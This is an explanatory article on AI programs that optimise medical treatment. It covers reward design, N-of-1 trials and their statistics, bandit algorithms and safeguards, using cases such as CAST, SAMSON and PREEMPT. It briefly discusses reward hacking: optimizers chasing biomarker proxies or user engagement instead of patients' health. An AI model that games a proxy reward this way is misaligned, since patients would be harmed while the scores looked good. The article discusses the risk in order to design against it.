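Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude call frequent rewards tied to the body's responses the "principal defense" against reward hacking. They estimate that in chronic disease, a reward based on death gives a program about one event to learn from per 100 patient-years. A reward for bringing a biomarker under control gives about 20, and adding rewards for partial improvement gives 70 to 150. Home blood pressure readings could raise this to between 500 and 3,000.

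Their proposed reward gives credit at three milestones, with values based on Medicare's ACCESS targets. For high blood pressure, the first is a drop in systolic pressure of at least 15 mm Hg. The second is a larger partial improvement or a completed step in treatment, such as reaching the full dose of a drug. The third is keeping blood pressure below 130/80. The program loses some reward for each action, to reflect the burden on patients and staff.

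Singh and colleagues tested this reward on simulated patients, with training data from simulated clinicians of varying skill. The table shows the share of patients who reached control.

| How treatment was chosen | High blood pressure | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| By the simulated clinicians | 14% | 27% |
| By a program with milestone rewards that learned equally from all clinicians | 14% | 16% |
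| By a program with milestone rewards that learned mainly from the better clinicians | 12% | 17% |
| By a program with one reward at the end that learned mainly from the better clinicians | 18% | 42% |

The single reward at the end worked best, contrary to the argument for frequent rewards. Singh and colleagues suggest that the milestones gave too much credit for partial improvement, which weakened the incentive to reach full control. They expect milestones to work better with a more detailed description of each patient, but have not tested this yet.

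The result is not evidence for rewarding survival either, because the reward at the end still depended on controlling a biomarker, and the simulation tracked blood pressure and HbA1c, not strokes, falls or deaths.

Aiming for faster control may also add a risk. Singh and colleagues treat stalled improvement as a sign that the current plan is wrong, and their design responds with more outreach and a more urgent drug review. More treatment may be right for an undertreated patient, but the ACCORD trial suggests it may be dangerous for one who has already received a lot.

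The proposed design includes human review, but some routine medication increases would go ahead if the clinician did not respond in time. This is closer to closed-loop control than to action with approval, because a busy clinician's silence would count as consent.

More data would help a program rewarded for survival, because survival is the right target but provides little information to learn from. Biomarkers provide plenty of information, but if they are the wrong target, more data would only make the program better at pursuing them. DeepEN's combination of small biomarker rewards and a large survival reward is a reasonable compromise, but its estimated advantage comes from past records, and a trial that counted deaths would test it much better.

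### Learning the reward from doctors' notes

Some of the researchers behind DeepEN have tried to avoid writing a formula by hand. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) instead used discharge summaries, in which doctors describe a patient's illness, treatment and recovery. These summaries can show whether a survivor recovered well or left hospital with lasting organ damage, whereas a reward for survival treats both outcomes the same.

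A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant death after a rapid decline that doctors might have been able to change, 2 meant death after a long illness that did not respond to treatment, and 5 meant survival with a good recovery. The researchers then trained a reward function on pairs of patients from a group of 25,370 intensive care stays. If the rewards over the two patients' stays add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the first patient had the better course is

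e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Training adjusted the rewards to match the language model's rankings, giving more weight to pairs whose scores were far apart and whose summaries contained more information about sepsis. A difference of 1 between two total rewards corresponds to a 73 percent probability that the higher one ranks better. The finished reward function gives a score every four hours based on the patient's condition and treatment, so its feedback is frequent and reflects the whole course of the illness.

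In tests on past records, the resulting policies were associated with more days without organ support and faster recovery from shock. Mortality was similar to that under policies rewarded for outcomes. As with DeepEN, no patient received the recommended treatment.

The learned reward is still a proxy. Doctors write discharge summaries after they know how the patient did, so a good outcome may make earlier decisions sound better than they were. The language model can also misread a summary, although three clinicians checked its scoring on a sample of 150. The scale also reflects value judgments that patients may not share. It ranks death after long, unsuccessful treatment above a rapid death, while some people would much rather die quickly than spend their last weeks on a ventilator.

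## What can an N-of-1 trial show about one person's treatment?

An N-of-1 trial can show whether a treatment changes a symptom or biomarker in one person, as long as the effect appears and fades quickly. The person alternates several times between two treatments, or between a treatment and a placebo, usually in random order. This tests a treatment much better than starting it and watching the readings, which is how most AI optimizers would learn about a person. The trial cannot show whether the treatment will prolong that person's life.

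### Why a better reading proves little

Suppose someone's systolic blood pressure averages 142 mm Hg in January. They start taking a magnesium supplement, and in March the average is 135. The supplement may have worked, but blood pressure also tends to fall as the weather warms, and the person may have started walking to work in February. They may be calmer during measurements because they expect a good result. Any two averages also differ a little by chance.

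Another explanation is regression to the mean. People usually start a treatment after an unusually bad reading, and the next reading is likely to be closer to their normal level. If someone's weekly average blood pressure varies randomly around 136 mm Hg and they start treatment in a week when it reaches 142, the best prediction for the following week is 136. A useless treatment would then seem to have lowered their pressure by 6 mm Hg.

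Side effects can mislead people in the same way. Howard, Wood and Francis explain in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (2022) that patients tend to stop a drug when their symptoms are worst and restart it when they feel well. Their symptoms are therefore likely to improve after stopping and worsen after restarting, so the drug seems to cause them even if it has no effect.

An AI optimizer that changes treatment after every bad reading has this problem too. Readings would tend to improve after its changes whether or not the changes worked, so it could learn to rate useless treatments as effective. Randomizing when treatment starts solves this because the timing no longer depends on recent readings.

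Some effects are so large that an informal test is fairly convincing. In a 2019 letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, the physician Alexander Smith described giving up milk products for eight weeks because of chronic inflammation of the esophagus. The symptoms went away, then came back when Smith returned to ice cream, butter and milk. A 5 mm Hg change in blood pressure is much harder to detect, since ordinary day-to-day variation can easily be larger.

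Large group trials avoid these errors, but they estimate an average effect across many people. Giving each person both treatments once is not enough to show who benefits, according to Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026) in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*. People who seem to respond the first time often do not respond when researchers repeat the comparison. An N-of-1 trial therefore repeats the comparison several times in the same person.

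### From one asthma patient to a reporting standard

Lancelot Hogben and Max Sim presented the idea of N-of-1 trials to physicians in 1953, but it attracted little interest until Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University took it up. In 1986 he and his colleagues described a trial in one patient with severe asthma. More than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published N-of-1 trials, according to *N-of-1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025).

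CENT, the CONSORT Extension for N-of-1 Trials, is a reporting standard published in 2015. Researchers who follow it describe the treatments, the number and length of the periods, how they randomized the order, who knew which treatment the patient was taking, and which outcomes they chose in advance. A companion standard, SPENT, covers the plan that researchers write before a trial starts.

Many trials still have weak analyses. One review that De Carvalho and colleagues describe found that 84 percent of medical N-of-1 trials did not account for how successive readings tend to resemble each other. Almost half did not publish their raw data, so nobody else could correct the analysis.

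### Designing a trial for one person

An N-of-1 trial suits a chronic, stable condition when there is real doubt about which treatment is better for the person. For example, it could test whether a particular drug lowers someone's blood pressure at home. An antibiotic that cures an infection would be a poor candidate, because the infection would be gone before the next comparison.

Before the trial starts, the person chooses a main outcome, such as the average morning cuff reading in the second week of each two-week period. If they instead checked ten unrelated measures afterwards, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one "effect" of a useless drug. Recording side effects such as dizziness also makes sense.

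The order of treatments can also bias the result. Suppose A is the placebo, B is a drug that does nothing, and blood pressure falls by 1 mm Hg each period because spring is arriving. The order AABB would make the drug look 2 mm Hg better than the placebo, ABAB would make it look 1 mm Hg better, and ABBA would show no difference. The usual solution is to divide the trial into pairs of periods and toss a coin in each pair to decide which treatment comes first. A steady trend then favors neither treatment on average.

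Practical concerns can limit the choice of the order of treatments. Konigorski and colleagues describe a study that compared two diets for children with inflammatory bowel disease in eight-week periods. Parents worried that their children could not follow the stricter diet for 16 weeks in a row, so the researchers used only the alternating orders ABAB and BABA. Even so, only 24 of the 54 children completed all four periods.

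Blinding means hiding which treatment the person is taking, usually with a placebo that looks identical to the drug. This prevents the person's expectations from biasing the results toward either treatment. People know when they are taking a brisk walk or eating a low-salt meal, so a trial of either one measures the combined effect of the treatment and the person's beliefs about it. That result can still be useful to someone who plans to continue the treatment with the same beliefs, but it doesn't show how the treatment works.

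A carryover effect occurs when one treatment is still acting in the next period. To avoid it, researchers can add a washout, a gap without treatment that lets the first drug wear off. If stopping treatment would be unsafe, they can switch directly and ignore the first readings of each period. In the blood pressure example, using only the second week's readings gives the old drug time to wear off and the new one time to work.

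The plan also needs a stopping rule. Serious side effects should end a period or the whole trial immediately. Stopping because the results look good is more of a problem, since each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. Someone who checks five times during a trial of a useless drug, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will find an effect about 14 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

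Some established rules let people check results early without this error by requiring much stronger evidence at the first looks than at the last. Malenica, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials*, developed intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. These intervals would suit an app, because people are more likely to continue a trial if they can see their results as it runs.

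The final analysis should not treat every reading as independent evidence. If the correlation between successive daily readings is 0.5 and fades steadily over longer gaps, 14 days of readings contain about as much information on the average as 5 independent readings. A watch that measures every minute produces far more readings but not proportionally more evidence. *Conducting research in individual patients*, an account of two series of N-of-1 trials, recommends averaging the readings within each period and comparing the averages.

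### Four pairs of blood pressure readings

Suppose the person completes four pairs of two-week periods, taking the drug in one period of each pair and a placebo in the other. Within each pair, subtracting the average systolic pressure on the placebo from the average on the drug gives differences of −6, −2, −7 and −5 mm Hg. The mean difference is −5, so the best estimate is that the drug lowers this person's systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg.

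The usual 95 percent confidence interval is

−5 ± 3.18 × (2.16 / √4), or about −8.4 to −1.6 mm Hg.

Here 2.16 is the standard deviation of the four differences, and 3.18 is the multiplier from Student's t distribution for a sample of four. The interval excludes zero, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.02, which is statistically significant by the usual standard.

A randomization test gives a different answer. It calculates how often the coin tosses alone would produce a result at least this extreme. If the drug does nothing, the person would have had the same readings whichever tablet they took, so reversing the order in the first pair would turn −6 into +6. Four coin tosses can produce 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely orders. Only the actual order and the order with all four pairs reversed give an average at least 5 mm Hg from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

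With four pairs, this test cannot give a p-value below 0.125. Even a drug that lowered blood pressure by 50 mm Hg in every pair would get 0.125. A program that required a p-value below 0.05 would therefore reject every treatment it tested with four pairs.

The two methods disagree because the confidence interval also assumes that the differences are independent and normally distributed around the true effect. Four differences are far too few to check this. If the assumption is roughly right, the interval is a reasonable summary. The randomization test doesn't need it, because the person running the trial knows how the coin tosses worked, but four tosses provide very little evidence on their own. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* makes the same point about randomization tests in general, which control false alarms but can miss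 small effects.

The drug probably lowers this person's blood pressure, by an amount that could be anywhere from trivial to substantial. Neither "the drug works, p = 0.02" nor "no significant effect, p = 0.125" describes this result well. This evidence may be enough to continue a cheap drug that causes no side effects, but not one that makes the person dizzy.

Adding pairs would reduce the lowest possible p-value, which is 0.063 with five pairs and 0.031 with six, but six pairs of two-week periods take 24 weeks instead of 16. Another option is to keep eight periods and randomize them all together, with four on each treatment. That allows 70 orders and a p-value as low as 0.029, but one of those orders puts the drug in the last four periods, where a seasonal trend could easily be mistaken for a drug effect.

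The randomization method can change a trial's conclusion even when the readings are identical. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* gives an example with eight patients in which the same outcomes produce p-values from 0.047 to 0.125, depending on the method. Whoever runs the trial, including a program, has to choose the method and the statistical test before seeing any results.

### Borrowing information from other people

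Results from other people can make a short trial more informative. In a Bayesian analysis, the estimate for one person is a weighted average of their own result and the average result among similar people:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × average of others, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s is the uncertainty of the person's own result (its standard error), and τ is how much the drug's true effect varies between people. The person's own result gets more weight when the trial is precise or when the drug's effect varies widely between people.

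Suppose that in trials of similar people, the drug lowers blood pressure by 8 mm Hg on average, with τ = 3, and the difference between paired periods has a standard deviation of 4 mm Hg. The mean of four differences then has a standard error of 2, and w = 9 / (9 + 4), or about 0.69. The estimate for this person moves from −5 to −5.9 mm Hg, with a 95 percent interval from −9.2 to −2.7. The same calculation gives an 88 percent chance that the drug lowers this person's pressure by at least 4 mm Hg, which is more useful for a decision than a p-value.

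Pooling can mislead when a person is unusual. If the drug had made no difference in this person's four pairs, the formula would still give an estimated fall of about 2.5 mm Hg, because the drug worked for other people. The spread between people is also hard to estimate from only a few trials. Konigorski and colleagues urge extreme care with fewer than ten trials, although that advice comes from research on ordinary group trials.

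Pooled results can also show that a treatment does not work. *The N-of-1 Trials and where to use them in Rheumatology* (Grammatikopoulou, Gkouvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a series in which 14 children and adolescents with arthritis alternated between the drug amitriptyline and a placebo. A Bayesian analysis found a very low probability that the drug reduced their pain. In an older series, 23 adults with fibromyalgia tested the same drug. Because of their results, about a third stopped taking it when they would otherwise have continued indefinitely. An optimizer that only adds treatments would never reveal that one does not work.

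### SAMSON: are statins to blame for the symptoms?

Many people stop taking statins because of muscle pain or tiredness, although these symptoms are about as common on placebo in large blinded trials. The SAMSON trial investigated this in people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects that began within two weeks. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports that 60 people entered the trial and 49 completed it.

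Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four contained atorvastatin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms every day in an app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable. They could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill.

| Type of month | Average symptom score | Tablet months stopped early |
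|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | – |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 17.2% |
| Statin | 16.3 | 21.6% |

Participants felt much worse when they took tablets, but it made little difference whether the tablets contained a statin. Howard and colleagues calculated that 90 percent of the increase in symptoms on statins also occurred on placebo. They attribute this overlap to the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces real symptoms.

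The researchers needed the months with empty bottles to distinguish symptoms caused by taking a tablet from aches that the person had all the time. They also needed the placebo months, because symptoms rose when people started taking either statins or placebo and fell within days of stopping. A program that tracked only statin use and symptoms would therefore have attributed the symptoms to the drug, even if it had chosen the timing at random.

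Six months after the SAMSON trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again. This is encouraging for people who had given up on the drugs, but the trial had no comparison group, so some participants might have restarted anyway. Mijnster, Roeters van Lennep and colleagues (2026) have published the plan for *N=1-studies In Statin-intolerance; Objectifying Nocebo Effects (NISONE)*, a Dutch randomized trial testing whether clinics can use N-of-1 trials to help people return to statins.

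SAMSON's average result does not rule out real side effects in particular people. One participant had marked symptoms in both statin months but left before trying a placebo month, so the trial could not show whether the statin was responsible. The researchers had planned to calculate the share of symptoms due to the nocebo effect separately for each person, but some people had almost the same symptoms on statins as on no tablets, which meant dividing by a number close to zero. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62 to 67, so the researchers pooled everyone's scores instead. An app that reported this ratio to each user would have given some of them meaningless numbers.

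### PREEMPT: do people who run these trials end up healthier?

A well-designed N-of-1 trial can answer a person's question without improving their health. The PREEMPT trial tested whether N-of-1 trials do both for people with chronic muscle, joint or bone pain. *The PREEMPT study* (Barr, Marois and colleagues, 2015) describes the plan. Patients and their clinicians would choose two treatments to compare, and an app would remind patients which one to use and prompt them to report their pain each day. Patients would use each treatment two to four times, for one or two weeks at a time.

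In *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*, Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues randomly assigned 108 patients to run an N-of-1 trial with a mobile app and 107 to usual care. After six months, pain interfered less with daily life in both groups. The N-of-1 group did slightly better, by 1.4 points on a scale from 41 to 78, but the confidence interval ran from 2.9 points better to 0.2 points worse. Patients in that group were also more involved in decisions about their drugs, and 88 percent thought the app could help people like them.

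In a commentary, Reza Mirza and Guyatt, who had done much to promote the method, called N-of-1 trials a "beautiful idea being vanquished by cruel and ugly evidence". McDonald, McGree and Bazzano thought this was premature. They pointed out in a 2019 letter that more than three-quarters of the N-of-1 group had found no difference between their two treatments, so those patients had no better treatment to switch to. If a quarter of the group had each gained 4 points by switching, the group's average gain would have been only 1 point.

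The short periods may have hidden some real differences, since exercise or acupuncture can take longer than a week or two to help. But many of the treatments may have been about equally good for the person, in which case a longer trial would not have helped. Kravitz and colleagues did not track whether patients kept using the treatment that had done better. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials*, a follow-up of 87 participants, found that preferences did not always move in the expected direction after people saw their results.

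Other studies have been similarly inconclusive. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) found 12 trials that compared N-of-1 trials with other care, eight of which had published results. Only one showed a benefit in its main outcome, which was parents' acceptance of a drug for attention deficit disorder. That trial had assigned families by clinic instead of at random. Most trials were too small to detect a modest benefit. The evidence supports using N-of-1 trials to answer a specific question, but not yet as a routine way to improve health.

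### How an AI could run the trial

Software can cheaply handle the scheduling, reminders, data collection and statistics that make up much of the work in an N-of-1 trial. A program could randomize the periods, collect readings from a blood pressure cuff or glucose sensor, ask about symptoms, notice missing data and update the analysis each day. It could also suggest which treatments to test. *Advancing Precision Nutrition Through Multimodal Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining N-of-1 trials with AI for diet, where people's responses differ greatly. In one study, the rise in glucose after the same portion of white bread varied more than fourfold between people.

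Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, argue that AI predictions cannot replace N-of-1 trials. They cite models that predicted the results of schizophrenia treatment well within one clinical trial but did no better than chance in others. In their proposed system, a model trained on many people's data suggests treatments, an N-of-1 trial tests the most promising ones, and a Bayesian analysis combines the model's predictions with the trial's results.

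They illustrate this with an invented patient, Alice, who has 12 migraine days a month. The model estimates each treatment's chance of being the best option:

| Treatment | Predicted effectiveness | Chance of being the best | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 0.72 | 30% | Yes |
| Regular sleep | 0.68 | 32% | Yes |
| Propranolol | 0.65 | 15% | No |
| Less caffeine | 0.61 | 23% | No |

Alice then compares magnesium, regular sleep and a placebo over six two-week periods. One possible result in the example is a 90 percent chance that magnesium prevents at least two migraine days a month and a 70 percent chance that regular sleep does.

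The result in this example could also depend heavily on the model's prediction, because Alice tries each option only twice and her own data would be weak. The 25 percent cutoff excludes propranolol, although its predicted effectiveness is close to that of magnesium. Alice will also know when she is keeping regular hours, so expectation could affect that comparison.

The proposal includes sensible limits. Software could test supplements and changes in habits with the person's consent, but testing common drugs would require clinical oversight, and surgery and chemotherapy would be excluded. Severe symptoms would stop the trial automatically and alert the care team. Using the system widely for drugs would require an ethics review, although whether one person's trial counts as research is a separate question.

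The choice of outcome matters just as much when software runs the trial. Konigorski and colleagues suggest that a program could also use N-of-1 trials to personalize its own behavior by comparing versions of itself on user satisfaction and engagement. Random assignment would correctly identify the version people use most, but that version might not give the best health advice.

### Adaptive trials and bandit algorithms

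In a standard N-of-1 trial, the person spends half the time on a treatment that may be worse. An adaptive trial uses the results so far to choose the next treatment. Some adaptive trials use bandit algorithms, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing several machines has to decide whether to keep playing the one that has paid best or try the others to learn more about them.

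The oldest method, Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. The program calculates the probability that each treatment is the best, given the results so far, and uses these probabilities to choose the next treatment. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) simulates it for two treatments with success rates of 30 and 45 percent. As results accumulate, more and more patients get the better treatment.

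In the blood pressure example, the first two differences were −6 and −2 mm Hg. If such differences typically vary by 4 mm Hg and the program has no other information, the probability that the drug lowers blood pressure is 92 percent. Thompson sampling would therefore choose the drug for the next period with that same probability. If the program instead completed all four pairs before adapting, the probability would be 99 percent, and it would almost never use the placebo again.

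A designer can make the program more cautious by adjusting the probabilities:

chance of choosing the drug = p^τ / (p^τ + (1 − p)^τ).

Here p is the probability that the drug is better, and τ now sets how strongly the program favors the leading treatment. A τ of 1 gives ordinary Thompson sampling, and 0 gives a coin toss. With τ at 0.5, the chance of choosing the drug is 77 percent after two pairs and 93 percent after four. The person gets more placebo than under ordinary Thompson sampling but learns more about the difference between the treatments.

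Shifting quickly to the leading treatment has two main risks. First, suppose an effective drug looks 4 mm Hg worse than placebo in the first pair because the person slept badly that week. The probability that the drug is better would fall to 16 percent. If that figure did not change, the program would take about six periods, or three months, on average to try the drug again. Second, blood pressure can follow a trend over time. If it falls in spring just as the program is using more of one treatment, the seasonal fall will look like an effect of that treatment. Keeping some randomization within each pair of periods reduces both problems.

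Adaptive trials are most useful when there are many options, because comparing them two at a time would take too long. The program can also choose treatments to learn about their effects rather than for their immediate benefit. *Bayesian adaptive N-of-1 trials for estimating population and individual treatment effects* (Senarathne, Overstall and McGree, 2019) presents a method that picks the next treatment to make the estimated effects more precise. The paper compares the method with a bandit and with ordinary randomization, and recommends it as an efficient design.

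There is little reason to rush a trial of a single blood pressure drug. Four pairs of two-week periods include eight weeks on placebo, about 1.5 percent of the time if the person then takes the drug for ten years. A clearer answer is worth those eight weeks unless the person's blood pressure is high enough to make going without treatment for that long dangerous. For migraine, every week on a worse treatment can mean more days in pain, so there is more reason to switch early.

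## What do N-of-1 trials miss, and which other safeguards are needed?

An N-of-1 trial can show that a treatment changed one person's biomarker, but not that the change will lengthen that person's life. Encainide, one of the drugs that raised the death rate in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), would have passed an N-of-1 trial. Detecting that kind of harm requires counting deaths in large groups. An AI optimizer therefore needs to be tested in a large randomized trial itself or limited to treatments that have already passed one. Other safeguards, such as minimum values for targets and separate checks on symptoms, protect against different failures.

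### Encainide would have passed

An N-of-1 trial measures only the change in the biomarker. *Design and Implementation of N-of-1 Trials* (2014), a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, accepts these trials for conditions without symptoms only if there is a valid biomarker, such as blood pressure. Evidence that the biomarker is worth changing has to come from other sources.

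Suppose that in 1987 a heart attack survivor with 200 extra heartbeats an hour ran a careful N-of-1 trial of encainide, alternating between the drug and an identical-looking placebo for four pairs of two-week periods. Extra beats fell to about 20 an hour in every period on the drug and returned to about 200 on placebo, and the person felt the same throughout. A statistician would correctly conclude that encainide suppressed this person's extra beats.

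The person would also probably survive the trial. In CAST's final count, 56 of 755 patients (7.4 percent) died on encainide or flecainide and 25 of 743 (3.4 percent) died on placebo, over an average of ten months. If deaths occurred at a steady rate and 1,000 people ran this 16-week trial, about 20 would die during it, 7 of them because of the drug. The other 980 would finish with a convincing result in the drug's favor. If they all then took encainide for ten months, about 40 of them would die because of it.

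The CAST investigators came close to running this experiment, because they admitted people to the main trial only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats. Among these responders, the trial's *Preliminary report* lists 33 arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests in 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, compared with 9 in 725 on placebo. A good individual response did not protect patients even from the kind of death the drugs were meant to prevent.

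A more recent drug, bardoxolone methyl, had a similar history. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (Unwin, Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drug raised a standard estimate of kidney function by 8 to 10 mL/min/1.73 m² in people with diabetic kidney disease. Investigators then stopped a trial of more than 2,000 patients early because of excess cardiovascular events. Later analysis suggested that the drug may have caused fluid overload and heart failure. An N-of-1 trial that measured only kidney function would have favored bardoxolone.

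### Effects that do not stay in their own period

N-of-1 trials need effects that fade when treatment stops, but a stroke does not go away when the person switches to placebo. AHRQ rules out these trials for conditions that worsen rapidly or are prone to sudden stroke or death, and *N-of-1 trials*, a 2023 review, rules out diseases with infrequent symptoms. Even in a stable condition, a trial is likely to miss rare side effects. If a drug causes dangerous bleeding in 1 percent of users a year, the chance of seeing it during eight weeks on the drug is about 1 in 650.

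Treatments that act slowly make an N-of-1 trial impractically long. Unwin and colleagues note that drugs intended to reduce scarring in the kidneys typically take 6 to 12 months to show an effect. Four pairs of six-month periods would take four years, and the person's kidney disease could get much worse in that time.

An N-of-1 trial can miss cumulative damage entirely. Suppose a drug does one unit of permanent damage in each period of use, and the person takes it first in each of four pairs of drug and placebo periods. Total damage at the end of each period is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 units. The average is 2.5 for both drug and placebo periods, so the drug looks harmless. If the placebo came first in every pair, the difference would be 1 unit, only a quarter of the final damage.

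Carryover can hide a benefit in a similar way. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 mm Hg but half of that effect persists through the placebo periods, the measured difference is 4 mm Hg. An optimizer that accepted this figure might add a second drug that the person doesn't need. Readers often can't judge this risk from trial reports. *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015* (Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues, 2015) describes a review of 100 reports of N-of-1 trials. In 91 percent of them, the researchers did not report whether anyone had checked for carryover.

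The result also depends on the person's condition staying roughly the same. AHRQ gives the example of people with both heart failure and kidney disease who take diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid. Their doses need such careful adjustment that fixed treatment periods are unsuitable. Even when a condition is stable, a result can go out of date. Someone who loses 10 kilograms after the trial may need less blood pressure medication than the trial result indicated.

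### Thirty markers at once

A person with a watch, a glucose sensor and regular blood tests could track 30 markers. If the markers were unrelated and each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, a useless treatment would have a 79 percent chance of appearing to affect at least one. Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani (2017), in *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, warn that testing more outcomes produces more false claims of effectiveness.

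AHRQ says that multiple testing "is not an issue" in N-of-1 trials, because the aim is to choose a treatment for one patient, not to announce a discovery. That is reasonable if the patient names two outcomes in advance, such as pain and sleep, and weighs both results, but much less so if a program scans 30 markers and continues whichever treatment produced the most impressive change. The patient then takes a drug because of a chance result, which harms the patient even if nobody publishes it.

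### What these trials still prevent

If an N-of-1 trial measures the outcome itself, there is no gap between biomarker and outcome. Someone can test directly whether a drug eases their pain or helps them climb stairs, at least if those effects appear within weeks.

N-of-1 trials can also reduce needless treatment. Samuel and colleagues found that people who ran N-of-1 trials used less medication in two randomized comparisons. One of these concerned theophylline, a drug for chronic lung disease. Both findings were secondary results from small trials, so they are suggestive at best. De Carvalho and colleagues describe N-of-1 trials in which patients with one form of heart failure compared staying on a beta blocker with stopping it. Stopping a drug that doesn't help also ends any off-pathway harm it causes, including harm the trial could not have measured.

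A drug can help a patient without changing the marker. For example, an N-of-1 trial that counted extra heartbeats could have led a heart attack survivor to stop a beta blocker that was protecting them.

Daily ratings can reveal side effects that people have blamed on age or stress. For example, a person may not notice that they are more tired in every period on a drug until they see the results. This works only if the ratings cover symptoms and someone reviews them. In the review that Shamseer and colleagues describe, 64 percent of reports did not state whether any harm had occurred.

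### Why counting deaths takes so many people

A standard approximation gives the number of people that a trial needs in each group:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d².

Here p is the average risk of death in the two groups and d is the difference in risk between them. The number 16 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Suppose a program raises its users' annual risk of death from 1.0 to 1.2 percent. The average risk is 0.011 and the difference is 0.002, so

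n = 16 × 0.011 × 0.989 / 0.002² ≈ 43,500.

The trial would need about 43,500 people in each group for one year, or 87,000 in total. If a million people used the program, the same increase would cause 2,000 extra deaths a year.

| Annual risk of death without and with the program | People needed in each group for one year |
|---|---|
| 1.0% and 2.0% | 2,400 |
| 1.0% and 1.5% | 7,900 |
| 1.0% and 1.2% | 43,500 |
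| 1.0% and 1.1% | 166,000 |

Halving the difference a trial needs to detect roughly quadruples the number of people required. About 750 people in each group were enough for a clear answer in CAST because its patients had a high risk of death and the drugs doubled it. A health app with mostly healthy users would need far more people to detect a similar relative increase.

A longer trial needs fewer people. If the annual risks stayed at 1.0 and 1.2 percent, a five-year trial would need about 9,000 people in each group. However, the program could harm many other users while researchers waited for the result, and its developers would probably have changed it several times by then.

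### Target ranges with lower limits

An optimizer with a target range does not score better by lowering a marker that is already low enough. For blood pressure, a designer might set a range of 115 to 129 mm Hg and require the program to stop adding treatment when pressure is below 120 and to propose reducing treatment when it is below 110. These numbers are illustrative, and a frail person might need higher ones. Automated insulin pumps already have a lower limit, and they increased the time glucose stayed in range without increasing severe low glucose. The program should apply the lower limit to individual readings as well as to averages.

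A target range protects against overshooting only if it is well chosen. The trials of higher hemoglobin targets in kidney disease show that a precise target can be harmful if it is set at the wrong level. A lower limit on extra heartbeats would not have made encainide safe either, because patients in CAST did not die from having too few.

### Paired measures that reveal harm

A paired measure is a second measurement that should get worse if the treatment is causing harm. AHRQ describes an imaginary patient who compares two drugs for a chronic cough. He and his wife rate the cough, and he also fills out a daytime sleepiness scale, because one drug can make people drowsy. At the end of the trial, he and his doctor can decide whether a milder cough is worth the drowsiness.

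For a blood pressure program, suitable paired measures include falls, dizziness on standing and kidney function. For bardoxolone, they might have included breathlessness and swollen legs, common signs of fluid overload. Unwin and colleagues suggest that detailed studies of blood flow and pressure might have predicted the problem before the large trial.

Making a serious harm a reason to stop is usually safer than subtracting it from the optimizer's score. If a fall subtracts 10 points and each 1 mm Hg reduction in blood pressure adds 1, a treatment that causes a fall still raises the score if it lowers blood pressure by 11 mm Hg. A rule that pauses treatment changes after any fall until a clinician has reviewed them does not let lower blood pressure offset the fall.

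Paired measures depend on someone guessing in advance how the treatment might cause harm. In CAST, fainting, heart failure and angina were about as common on placebo as on the drugs. A program could have asked patients about all three every day without finding any warning of the extra deaths.

### Restricting the program to treatments with outcome evidence

A more direct safeguard is to limit the optimizer to a list of treatments that have improved clinical outcomes in randomized trials. Each entry should name the treatment, the patients and the outcome. For example, one entry might allow an established blood pressure drug for adults with systolic pressure above 130 mm Hg, to prevent strokes and heart attacks. This rule would have ruled out encainide for heart attack survivors with extra heartbeats, because no trial had shown that it helped them live longer.

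Regulatory approval would be a weaker test. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the FDA approved flecainide in 1985 for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a prolonged and dangerously fast heart rhythm. A program allowed to use any approved drug for any purpose could therefore have given flecainide to people with occasional extra heartbeats.

Published evidence can also make a treatment look safer than it is. Heneghan and colleagues describe a review of 11 studies that compared published and unpublished accounts of side effects. Someone who read only the journal articles would have missed between 43 and 100 percent of the adverse events, with a median of 64 percent. Whoever maintains the list should also check regulators' reviews and full trial reports.

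The rule disadvantages people whom trials have neglected, such as those with rare diseases or several conditions at once. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied CAST's warning too broadly, and a program could make the same mistake by treating a lack of direct evidence as proof of harm. A reasonable compromise is to let the program make exceptions only with a clinician's approval.

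Simulated patients cannot yet replace outcome trials. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews programs that predict how a patient's condition would change under different treatments. The researchers caution that long-range predictions can become unreliable as errors build up. A simulator trained on records that omit the relevant deaths also could not predict them.

### Limits on dose and number of changes

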